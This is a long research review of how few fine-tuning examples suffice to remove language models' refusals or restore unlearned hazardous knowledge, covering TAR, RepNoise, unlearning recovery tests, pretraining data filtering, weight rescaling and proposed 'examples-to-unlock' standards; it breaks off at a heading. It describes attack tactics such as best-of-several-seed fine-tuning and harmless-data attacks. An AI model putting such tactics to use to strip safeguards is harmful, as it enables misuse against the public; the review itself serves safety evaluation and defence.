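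The proof depends on the outcome being settled early in the answer. But an answer that starts compliantly can still turn out to be useless or break off with a warning, in which case the later tokens do receive a gradient. Part of the proof also assumes that each position can be adjusted separately. A real language model uses the same weights at every position, so training the opening words can change later ones too. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues more generally that early tokens receive stronger gradients in any training of this type because they influence all the later predictions. That would make other fine-tuned behaviours shallow as well, so it can't by itself explain why refusals are special.

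Another account places the weakness in the model's late layers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves the model's internal representation of safety in place but disturbs the late layers that turn it into a refusal. Cao and colleagues likewise found that the fine-tuned models still contain information about which requests are harmful. The two accounts are compatible, since the late layers could determine the model's opening words.

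The explanation based on opening words applies only to behaviours that those words decide. It fits refusals and the ease of restoring them with one short example. It explains little about mathematics, where the model can go wrong at any step, or about image models, which don't produce their output word by word.

### A few directions among billions of weights

A more general explanation is that fine-tuning often needs to change a model in only a few directions. This fits the results with LoRA and with the few randomly chosen parameters in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*. It could also reduce the number of examples needed. Each example pushes the weights partly in a direction shared with the others and partly in a direction of its own, which depends on its subject and wording. If the individual parts are unrelated, ten examples make the shared part ten times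 as large but the rest only about three times as large (the square root of ten), so the common behaviour stands out from the accidental details.

Limiting training to a few directions still doesn't guarantee that a few examples will be enough, as the 13-number experiment by Morris and colleagues showed. The explanation also assumes that a useful direction exists, which must be a result of the model's earlier training. Even randomly chosen parameters can work, which suggests that many different changes to a model can often bring out the same hidden ability.

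The size of the change in a model's weights is a poor measure of what the model has learned. One compression method stores the difference between a fine-tuned model and the original at about one bit per parameter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare this with the size of the training data. Their smallest model has 3 billion parameters, so the difference would take about 3 billion bits, while the mathematics training data compress to about 30 million bits. The fine-tuned weights can't contain more information about the task than the data and the program that produced them, so at least 99% of those 3 billion bits must be redundant.

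*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, although safety depends on only a few directions among billions. In its account, such fine-tuning may miss those directions at first, as one would expect of an unrelated change, but the curvature of its own loss gradually steers the weights towards them, and the model is very sensitive to movement along them. According to the paper's main theorem, the damage to alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long does sixteen times the damage.

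This could explain how data without any harmful content can weaken refusals, which a simple choice between behaviours doesn't explain well. But in Cao and colleagues' runs that ended with weakened refusals, going from 200 to 1,600 harmless examples multiplied the typical rise in compliance by about two and a half, whereas a fourth-power law would multiply it by 4,096. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the theorem concerns a mathematical loss, while compliance is the percentage of requests that a model answers and can't exceed 100. Still, most of the damage in those runs came much earlier than the law predicts.

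## Can a model be built so that many more examples are needed?

If a few examples are enough because the model already has most of what it needs, a developer can try to raise the number required in two ways. The first is to make the model harder to fine-tune, which researchers have attempted by training it against simulated fine-tuning. The second is to ensure that the model lacks the knowledge the examples would draw on, either by removing that knowledge from a finished model (unlearning) or by keeping dangerous material out of its pretraining data.

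The aim is tamper resistance, meaning that a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the model's weights. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download one and switch off any filter or monitor outside the weights. Tamper resistance can only achieve so much, since someone with enough money could train a comparable model without safeguards.

Much of this work uses WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions test expert knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but fairly harmless itself. Guessing among the four options gives a score of 25%, so a successful safeguard keeps the score near 25% even after fine-tuning.

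### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR, which works like this:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard, for example by scrambling its internal activity on dangerous subjects.
2. Make a copy and fine-tune it for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
3. Measure how well the copy now handles the dangerous material, and change the original's weights so that a copy fine-tuned in this way would do worse.
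4. Train the original on ordinary text as well, to preserve its other abilities.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 750 times with different simulated attacks.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × (average of L_danger(attack(θ))) + λ₂ × L_ordinary(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after simulated fine-tuning, L_danger is low when the attacked copy does badly on dangerous material, and L_ordinary is low when the model keeps its other abilities. The two λs set how much weight each loss gets. TAR treats the change made by the attack as a fixed amount added to the original weights, so it can apply the gradient from the copy directly to the original. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of every original weight through all 64 steps.

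The choice of L_danger made a large difference. When the team maximised the copy's prediction error, the model learned to make the error rise sharply for the first few steps, but the simulated attacker then quickly recovered. When the team instead maximised the uncertainty of the copy's predictions, the model eventually held the attacker back for the whole simulated run.

The team tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. For comparison, it tested RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts the model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. The table gives average WMDP scores in per cent:

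| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before fine-tuning | RMU, after | TAR, before fine-tuning | TAR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Computer security | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

RMU and TAR look equally good before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning removes most of RMU's effect and leaves most of TAR's. However, TAR lowered the model's scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points, and it was less resistant to LoRA and similar methods than the averages suggest. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5% with ordinary refusal training.

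### Repeating the same attack

An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the current version claims resistance to hundreds. Between those versions, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the released model in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They reran three of TAR's own biology attacks five times each, for 1,000 steps, changing only the random seed. The scores TAR's developers had reported fell within the range of the new ones. But for all three attacks, the best of the five runs brought the model's score back above 60%, close to its level before the safeguard. An attacker can keep the best of several runs, so the average is the wrong figure for judging such a safeguard.

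Small changes to the training settings made the attacks succeed consistently. Even fine-tuning on biology text that the safeguard was supposed to leave alone largely restored the score. Qi and colleagues traced part of TAR's resistance to unstable training. The first few steps of some attacks produced enormous gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could recover any knowledge. This kind of resistance depends on how the attacker trains, and a model can have it while still retaining the knowledge.

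The outside tests also showed more damage to the model's other abilities. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. It also became more likely to answer harmful requests in general, giving harmful answers to 18.8% of the requests on one test, up from 4.3%.

RepNoise is another safeguard from 2024. Its developers reported that a protected chat model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, at two of the learning rates the worst of five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

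*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern across the field. Developers of safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but in other teams' tests the best safeguards have held for only several hundred training steps. Because the first figure counts examples and the second counts steps, the drop may be smaller than it looks. With 64 examples in each batch, 300 steps would process 19,200 examples. The TAR retest avoids this problem because both of its figures are in steps. The safeguard's developers had said it would last for 5,000 steps, and the retest broke it within 1,000.

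### Unlearning and the return of knowledge

Some unlearning methods reverse ordinary training on the unwanted text, changing the weights to make it less probable, and train normally on text the model should keep. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity, and other methods train the model on wrong answers.

According to Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning has consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps. As with erased image concepts, the knowledge may have stayed in the model, or the fine-tuning examples may have taught it afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates the two possibilities. They collected facts that give little help in guessing one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. After unlearning all of them, they retrained the model on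 628 and tested it on 157 others. They then calculated

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining)

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, when unlearning had left the model's general performance nearly intact. In one experiment with RMU, retraining still brought back most of the unlearned facts after unlearning strong enough to lower the model's score on material it was supposed to keep to 25%.

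The recovery rate somewhat overstates the attack's success, because a model that guesses among four options still scores 25%. If the original model scored 70%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which regains roughly four-fifths of the original's advantage over guessing. That is still strong evidence that most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

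To check that learning some facts doesn't teach the others, Deeb and Roger made up birthdays for invented people. A model that had never seen these birthdays reached only 31.2% on the untrained ones after training on the rest. When they first taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. Knowledge from a short fine-tuning run may therefore be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. If so, researchers who test unlearning on facts they have just taught the model will overestimate how well it works.

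In a more selective test, the model had to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35% after unlearning, and retraining on some of them quickly raised its accuracy on the rest to 83%. A method that hid every fact in a different part of the model might still escape detection, so a low recovery rate can't prove that the knowledge is gone. The test also covers only separate facts, not skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent pieces.

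These results give little evidence about the smallest number of examples needed, because Deeb and Roger always used hundreds. They do show why unlearning hasn't raised that number much, because the examples only have to elicit hidden knowledge rather than teach it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

An attacker can't recover knowledge that a model never learned, and would have to teach it instead. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in how the team had filtered the training data.

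The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 biology papers related to biological threats. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms, and the filter kept them without further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then checked the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train a model. For the "strong filter" model, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9% in a final phase on more carefully chosen text. The "weak filter" model used the classifier in the final phase, which removed only about 5% of the documents there.

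Filtering lowered the models' scores on the biology part of WMDP without any apparent loss on unrelated subjects:

| Model | All questions | Questions without obvious shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% |

The second column leaves out 405 of the 1,273 questions, which three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option gives 46% on the full set, so a score in the forties doesn't show much knowledge of biology. On a harder version of the test, which never presented the options together, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing.

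The team then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text it had filtered out. The longest runs took 10,000 steps and used 80,000 distinct examples twice each, for 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and the team estimates that they improved on earlier safeguards by more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly defeated circuit-breaking, the best existing method for suppressing knowledge after training. This would be expected if circuit-breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents the model from acquiring it.

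O'Brien and colleagues also compiled the largest amounts of fine-tuning in ten earlier studies that tried to bring back this kind of biological knowledge:

| Study | Most distinct examples | Largest batch | Most steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven other studies | 2 to 1,273 | 1 to 64 | 8 to 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 |
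| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 |

These figures measure how much fine-tuning each team tried. They don't measure how much the safeguards survived, since many attacks succeeded long before the end of the run. The table also shows that the number of steps is a poor guide to the number of examples. Tamirisa and colleagues used 86 times as many examples as Deeb and Roger in a third as many steps.

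Even 10,000 steps isn't a large obstacle. Each of the longest runs took about 17 hours on two powerful processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think that finding good training data may be harder. They note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and that data on truly dangerous procedures could be even harder to produce. If they're right, the number of distinct examples is a better guide to how hard an attack is than the number of steps. Nobody has yet measured how the effort put into such a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

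A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt, such as a scientific paper. Circuit-breaking helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning together with dangerous information in the prompt. The models were also fairly weak for their size, and a stronger model might infer more from the data the filter leaves in. Fine-tuning can also restore part of what developers left out of the training data, as it did with biological sequence models.

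Filtering doesn't seem to protect refusals either. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models from another project, one of them pretrained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to redirect, and it was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as complying with a request. Casper and colleagues, in a paper whose first two authors also led *Deep Ignorance*, report mixed results elsewhere too. Filtering out a whole scientific field has tended to work better than filtering out a narrow topic, and one attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss models was ineffective.

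### The same model can be made faster or slower to train

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) proves that removing information from a model can't guarantee that an attacker will need many training steps. This challenges the reasoning behind both unlearning and filtering. Rosati had also led the development of RepNoise.

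Their simplest counterexample is a model with one weight, a. The input x is either 1 or −1, the right answer is always x, and the model's output is a × x. When a = 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², so its gradient at a = 0 is −1, and a single step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1. The model is then right every time. It can learn this in one step because its structure already suits the task, and removing information leaves that structure in place.

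Two models with identical outputs can also learn at different speeds. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, a × b, and training should raise it from 1 to 2. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other. With a learning rate of 0.1, starting weights of 1 and 1 become 1.1 and 1.1 after one step, and the output rises to 1.21. Starting weights of 2 and 0.5 also give an output of 1, but they become 2.05 and 0.7, and the output rises to 1.435, about twice the gain.

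The same trick works on language models because parts of each attention layer depend only on the product of two weight matrices. Multiplying one matrix by a number and dividing the other by the same number leaves the model's outputs unchanged and requires no training or data. Any guarantee based only on what the model contains must therefore hold for the fastest-learning version an attacker can make this way.

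Rosati and colleagues tried this on the unfiltered and strong-filter models from *Deep Ignorance*. They trained each on 1,172 WMDP biology questions, four at a time for 293 steps, and held back 100 questions for testing. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the number of steps, which is the median:

| Model | Steps to reach 60% on the training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, held-back questions |
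|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling the filtered model closed the gap on the training questions, and rescaling the unfiltered model to slow its learning made it look more resistant than the filtered one. No question was repeated, so the number of steps gives the number of examples. The unfiltered model needed 500 examples to reach 60% in its original form and 900 after rescaling, although rescaling did not change its outputs before training.

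The paper's experiment doesn't fully support its claim that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is simply an artefact of how the weights were scaled. Rescaling closed only about three-fifths of the gap on the held-back questions, which are the better guide to what the model had learned. With 100 questions, the remaining six-point difference could be chance, but it could also be a real effect of filtering. The three runs do little to rule out chance, because they used the same test questions and differed only in the order of the training questions.

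The comparison is also incomplete. Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model and slowed down the unfiltered one, but didn't report trying to speed up the unfiltered one. By their own argument, a fair test would compare the fastest version of each. The gap might reappear in that test.

Their attack was also very different from the one that filtering had resisted. They trained on questions from the benchmark itself for 293 steps, while O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific text for up to 10,000. Their test included the questions that a model can answer from the options alone, so some of the improvement may come from learning to guess. They also used plain gradient descent, which applies one learning rate to every weight. Most fine-tuning of language models uses methods that adjust the step for each weight separately, and rescaling could have a larger or smaller effect on those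 methods.

The mathematical result doesn't depend on any of this, and a small experiment with unlearning supports it. Rosati and colleagues taught a small language model to sort news stories by subject, then removed its ability to recognise two of the four subjects. In a single pair of runs, rescaling cut the training needed to restore that ability from 280 steps to 25. Without rescaling, the unlearned models took 252 steps on average, while a pretrained model that had never learned to sort the stories took 75, so needing many steps is not evidence that the knowledge is gone.

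## Could the number of examples serve as a standard safety measure?

Example counts already reach policymakers. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief, reported that ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warned in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning.

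Both documents used the number to show that fine-tuning can be dangerous. If it instead became a standard safety measure, every developer would find a model's examples-to-unlock by the same method and publish the result before release.

### The case for counting examples

Most people can picture ten questions with answers, but few could judge whether 500 gradient steps or 5,000 bits is a lot. The number of examples also measures something an outsider needs before changing a model. For dangerous technical subjects, good examples may be the hardest thing to get, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

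Measuring the number of examples needed can be cheap. Suppose a developer tests seven dataset sizes (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 examples) and trains five copies of the model at each size. The 35 runs use 940 examples in total. At the 2023 price of less than $0.02 per example, the training would cost under $19. Training a larger model would cost more. Someone would also have to score the answers, and if each copy received 330 test requests, there would be 11,550 of them.

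A count of examples can also reveal differences that ordinary tests miss. Two versions of a chat model might both refuse 99% of harmful requests before any further training. If one gives way after ten examples and the other after 500, the second has safeguards that are clearly harder to remove, a difference that couldn't be seen in the refusal rates. Developers seem to have done little testing of this sort. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading developers of open-weight models rigorously tested what their models would do once the safeguards were gone. It would be reasonable to ask them to report this count, since it is inexpensive to measure.

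The case for this measure is weakest in linking the number of examples to what an outsider must collect. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that an attacker may not need to collect harmful examples, because a safety-trained model can supply them. They also note that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and share the altered copy. People who download that copy need no examples, so the count measures an obstacle only for the team that altered the model.

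### What a standard would have to fix

Two laboratories can compare their counts only if they have agreed on the conditions. In symbols, the measure could be the smallest number of examples n for which some permitted training set-up s satisfies both

H(n, s) ≥ L and A(n, s) ≥ 0.9 × A₀

Here H is the level of the behaviour after training, and L is the level that counts as unlocked. A is the trained model's score on a test of general ability, and A₀ is its score before training. The table gives one possible rule for each condition:

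| Condition | Possible rule | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Compliance with a fixed set of harmful requests | Losing refusals took ten examples, but broad misalignment took thousands |
| Level | Separate counts for 50% and 80% compliance | A model may pass one level much earlier than the other |
| Example pool | Several random draws from the same pool | A well-chosen set can work much better than an average one |
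| Training budget | Any learning rate and number of passes, up to a fixed number of steps | A single recipe suits some models better than others |
| Judge | One named version of a scoring model | Different judges flagged 10.3% and 88.8% of the same answers |
| Retained ability | A general test score no more than 10% lower | A model that produces nonsense has not unlocked anything useful |

If the example pool is public, anyone can use it to remove refusals, and a developer can train a model to resist those particular examples. A private pool avoids both problems, but a trusted organisation has to keep it secret and run the tests.

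### A worked example with Llama 2

The 2023 study behind the ten-example figure measured Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate as 0.3% before fine-tuning, 50.0% after 10 examples, 80.3% after 50 and 80.0% after 100. These four points give different counts for different levels:

| Level that counts as unlocked | Measured count | Where the true count could lie |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 1 to 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 to 10 |
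| 65% | 50 | 11 to 50 |
| 80% | 50 | 11 to 50 |
| 85% | None up to 100 | Above 100, or nowhere |

The last column assumes that the curve never falls and that the measured rates are exact. They aren't exact, because the team tested each model on a sample of 330 requests. For a true rate p, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / 330)

That is 5.4 percentage points at a rate of 50% and 4.3 points at 80%, so both example counts are fragile. After ten examples, exactly 165 of the 330 answers received the top score for harm. One fewer would have put the rate just below 50% and raised the number of examples needed to reach that level from 10 to 50. The 80% level requires 264 such answers, and the model gave 265 after fifty examples. Two fewer would have raised the number of examples needed from 50 to 100.

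Testing more dataset sizes would narrow the ranges. To find where the rate passes 65%, a researcher could test 30 examples, then 20 or 40 depending on the result, and keep halving the gap. If the curve rose steadily and had no random error, the researcher would need at most six more dataset sizes to find the exact number between 11 and 50.

Random error makes that precision pointless. Between 10 and 50 examples, the measured rate rose by about 0.76 percentage points per example, so an error of 5 points corresponds to roughly seven examples in either direction. If the rate rose in a straight line between the two measurements, it would pass 65% at about 30 examples, and a report that accounted for the error would give a range of about 23 to 37. Halving the error would take four times as many test requests, or 1,320.

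A finer curve could show whether the rate climbs gradually or jumps, and whether two or three examples would have been enough to reach 50%. It should be measured both with a fixed number of passes, as in the original experiment, and with a fixed number of steps. If ten examples repeated for the 25 steps that fifty examples received also produced a rate of 80%, the number of examples needed to reach that rate would drop from 50 to 10 or fewer, even though the model and its safeguard were the same.

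### Would another laboratory get the same number?

The retests of TAR and RepNoise give reason to doubt that the number of examples could serve as a standard measure, because a new random seed could be enough to defeat either safeguard. Attacks on RepNoise also succeeded more often and more consistently when Qi and colleagues reran the tests with a widely used training program instead of the developers' own. The protected model ended up as vulnerable as an unprotected one.

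Changing the question format altered the result without any training. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, no better than guessing. When the team put the same questions in the chat format that the model normally received and read the answers from its full replies, it scored above 45%. If a standard counted 45% as unlocked, the model would need further training under the first format but none under the chat format. A later version no longer had this weakness.

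The kind of example can change the count even more. RepNoise's developers reported that its refusals survived up to 10,000 harmful examples, but Qi and colleagues largely restored its harmful answers with 100 harmless ones. Harmless examples can therefore be a harder test for a safeguard like this, and the same model could have a published count above 10,000 or no higher than 100, depending on which pool the standard prescribed.

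The count also depends on which examples are drawn from a pool. With a target failure rate of 5%, some of the single safety examples that Zhang and colleagues tried would meet the target alone, giving a count of one, and others would not. Random draws would show this spread, which a single fixed set would hide.

Learning rate and the number of passes create a less obvious bias. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 models needed about five times as many passes as Llama 2 models to learn best, so limiting every model to the same few passes would probably make Llama 3 look harder to redirect than it is. Letting testers search for the best settings reduces this bias, but the measure then depends on how thoroughly they search.

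Keeping the best result of a search also inflates the score slightly. If 40 training set-ups all had a true compliance rate of 50%, and their errors on a 330-request test were independent, the best would score about 56% by chance. Testing the best set-up again on new requests would correct this.

Reporting an average can hide these problems. Of the 28 attacks in the original evaluation of TAR, 20 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same biology dataset with different settings. An average over all 28 appears to cover a wide range of attacks but mostly reflects one kind.

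Qi and colleagues compare such a measure to the rating of safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A count of examples could work the same way if it always came with its conditions, such as "more than 100 randomly drawn examples, with up to 500 steps". Calling a model "100-example safe" would leave out the conditions under which the claim is true.

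### TamperBench, the nearest existing standard

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) offer a common test of how well open models keep their safeguards. They applied nine attacks to 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model, two of them on harmless text from books. The ninth changes the model's internal activity but not its weights.

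For each fine-tuning attack on each model, the team ran 40 trials with different training settings. It rejected any trial that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%. From the rest, it kept the trial with the highest harm score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answers are. Every one of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defence reached 0.86 to 0.90.

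The limit on lost ability was necessary because, without it, the search sometimes chose a model that complied with everything but could do very little. For example, Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18% under one attack.

However, the limit compares each model only with its own score before the attack, so it doesn't cover damage done by a defence. The version of Llama protected by TAR had a worst-case harm score 0.12 lower than the unprotected version, but before any attack it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the unprotected version. A standard for safeguards should also compare each protected model's ability with that of the original, unprotected model.

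A weak model can also look safer than it is. After harmful attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model had an average harm score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The two refused about equally often (12% and 10%), but the small model's harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. If we counted the examples needed to unlock each model, the small one might appear to need more because it writes worse answers. Reporting refusals separately from answer quality would prevent that mistake.

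TamperBench uses 1,350 examples for every fine-tuning attack and measures the resulting harm, so it doesn't measure how many examples it takes to unlock a model. In a side experiment that comes close to measuring this, the best trials on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had harm scores of about 0.63 with 64 harmful examples and about 0.7 with 3,000. Nearly fifty times as many examples raised the score by only about 10%. If the threshold for unlocking were 0.6, the count would be 64 or fewer, but at 0.7 it could be anything up to about 3,000, and the same model would look far more resistant.

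The choice of judge could make a similar difference. Averaged over the harmful attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.85 with one judge model and 0.76 with another, even though the second was trained on scores produced with the first one's method. If 0.8 counted as unlocked, the average attack would succeed under the first judge but not the second. The changes that attacks caused in a model's score on the main test also correlated only moderately, at 0.54 to 0.71, with the changes on three other tests of harm.

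The team also showed how a developer could tune a defence to pass a weak test. They designed a mild attack of at most 64 steps, with 2% of the training data harmful, and then searched for the settings that made a defence called Booster most resistant to it. On Qwen3-8B, tuning cut the harm score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but the score under the full-strength attack was still at least 0.82. A standard with a fixed, small set of examples would encourage this kind of tuning, and the published counts could rise without the models becoming much harder to misuse.

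TamperBench could in principle measure how many examples it takes to unlock a model if the team repeated its searches with several dataset sizes. But the existing test involves 6,720 fine-tuning trials (21 models, 8 attacks and 40 trials for each pair). Seven dataset sizes would bring that to 47,040, before any repeats with different seeds. A measure based on a few runs and one recipe would take less compute, but another laboratory would be more likely to contradict its results.

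### Steps, compute, money and bits

Other units avoid some of these problems and have their own:

| Unit | A published figure | What the unit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 10 to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals | Length, repetition and how people chose the examples |
| Gradient steps | 5 for the ten-example run with Llama 2 | Batch size, learning rate and the effort of finding data |
| Compute | About 17 hours on two processors for O'Brien and colleagues' longest runs | The effort of finding data |
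| Money | Less than $0.20 for the run with GPT-3.5 Turbo | The difference between a hard task and an expensive service |
| Excess description length | A few bits to elicit much of some abilities | Reinforcement learning and rare but dangerous requests |
| Task complexity | 4,358 bits for 72% in school mathematics | The effort of finding the program |

The number of training steps is the weakest candidate for a standard measure, because Rosati and colleagues could change how many steps a model needed just by rescaling its weights. Rescaling affects the number of examples less when testers can raise the learning rate or repeat the same examples, but it can still affect it.

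Compute matters most when the examples are few and the training is long, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment with one mathematics problem. But it is a poor way to tell cases of refusal removal apart, because they all use so little of it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that removing a model's safeguards takes too little computing power to reach any threshold for a "significant modification". A rule that applied only to large training runs would miss the changes that worry safety researchers most.

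A measure in money can combine the costs of data, computing and skilled work, but published figures usually cover only the computing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for under $200. That is up to a thousand times the price of the run with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the gap may come from the models' sizes, the amount of training and how each team paid for it, so it doesn't show which safeguard was stronger. Cloud computing prices can also change while a model's safeguard stays the same.

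Excess description length (EDL) handles differences in the length of examples much better than a simple count. A developer could use it to compare a model redirected by ten long answers to one redirected by fifty short ones, without counting memorised details. But EDL is noisiest for very small datasets, which are the ones a developer would most often need to measure for safety.

All these units assume that an attacker trains the model, but some safeguards fall with no training at all, as Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also argues. Task complexity is the exception, because it measures prompts, training examples and adapters on one scale. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using it to judge the release of open-weight models. For an unsafe task T and a model with weights θ, they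 define the information that the model contains about the task as

I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T | θ)

C(T) is the length of the shortest program that reaches a stated score on task T without the model, and C(T | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches it with the model. Suppose the task takes 50 million bits without the model and 5,000 bits with it. Someone who downloads the weights gets nearly all of the necessary information from them. If the two lengths are almost equal, releasing the model hardly makes the task easier.

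This measure would also show how much protection refusal training adds. If ten short compliant answers, or about 2,000 bits, remove a model's refusals, then refusal training adds at most a few thousand bits to the program an attacker needs, however long the training took.

These lengths are hard to measure because researchers can find only upper limits for them. C(T) is especially hard to estimate because it requires finding a good program that does the task without a model, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't try to measure the difference. A more practical comparison might replace C(T) with the length of the shortest known program that uses a model that is already public. That would show how much the new release adds, though both figures would still be upper limits.

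Examples-to-unlock has the same limitation. Removing a safeguard with ten examples shows that ten are enough, but if 10,000 examples fail, ten may still succeed with a better choice of data or settings. A high count therefore partly reflects how hard the testers tried, so a standard based on this measure would be more reliable for rejecting claims of durable safeguards than for certifying them.

Of the six units, I would not expect any one to replace the others.

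### Have governments or companies adopted such a number?

So far, official documents have used the count more clearly as evidence than as a limit. Bengio and colleagues give policymakers the figure of fewer than 100 examples to support their view that protections for open-weight models remain immature. They also list among their main findings that 250 poisoned documents can create a backdoor, but they don't propose a minimum number that a safe model should withstand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point, without giving a figure, that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

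The framework by Tse and colleagues, which the Chinese AI developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI published in November 2026, directly addresses thresholds for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues write that such thresholds "have not yet been articulated". They note that a "small number" of harmful examples can undo safety training, but they set no number. They recommend an overall judgment about where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could cope.

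The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can release green-zone models in full, should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and should suspend the release of red-zone models. A model belongs in the green zone only if its risk stays acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. Whether that fine-tuning takes ten examples or 500 makes little difference to this test, since a determined group could obtain either number.

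The number of examples could still be useful in the framework's estimates of the risk that remains after safety training, because those estimates depend on how well the training survives changes to the model. Tse and colleagues want developers to report the wide uncertainty in the estimates. A range of counts, reported with the conditions that produced it, would do this better than a single number. Their framework doesn't rule out that a law, a technical standard or another company's policy already contains a numerical limit.

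## What does a low or high number predict?

Even a carefully measured count of examples describes only the training that produced it. People who quote one usually want to conclude something more, such as that the model had the ability all along or that someone is likely to misuse it.

### Was the ability already there?

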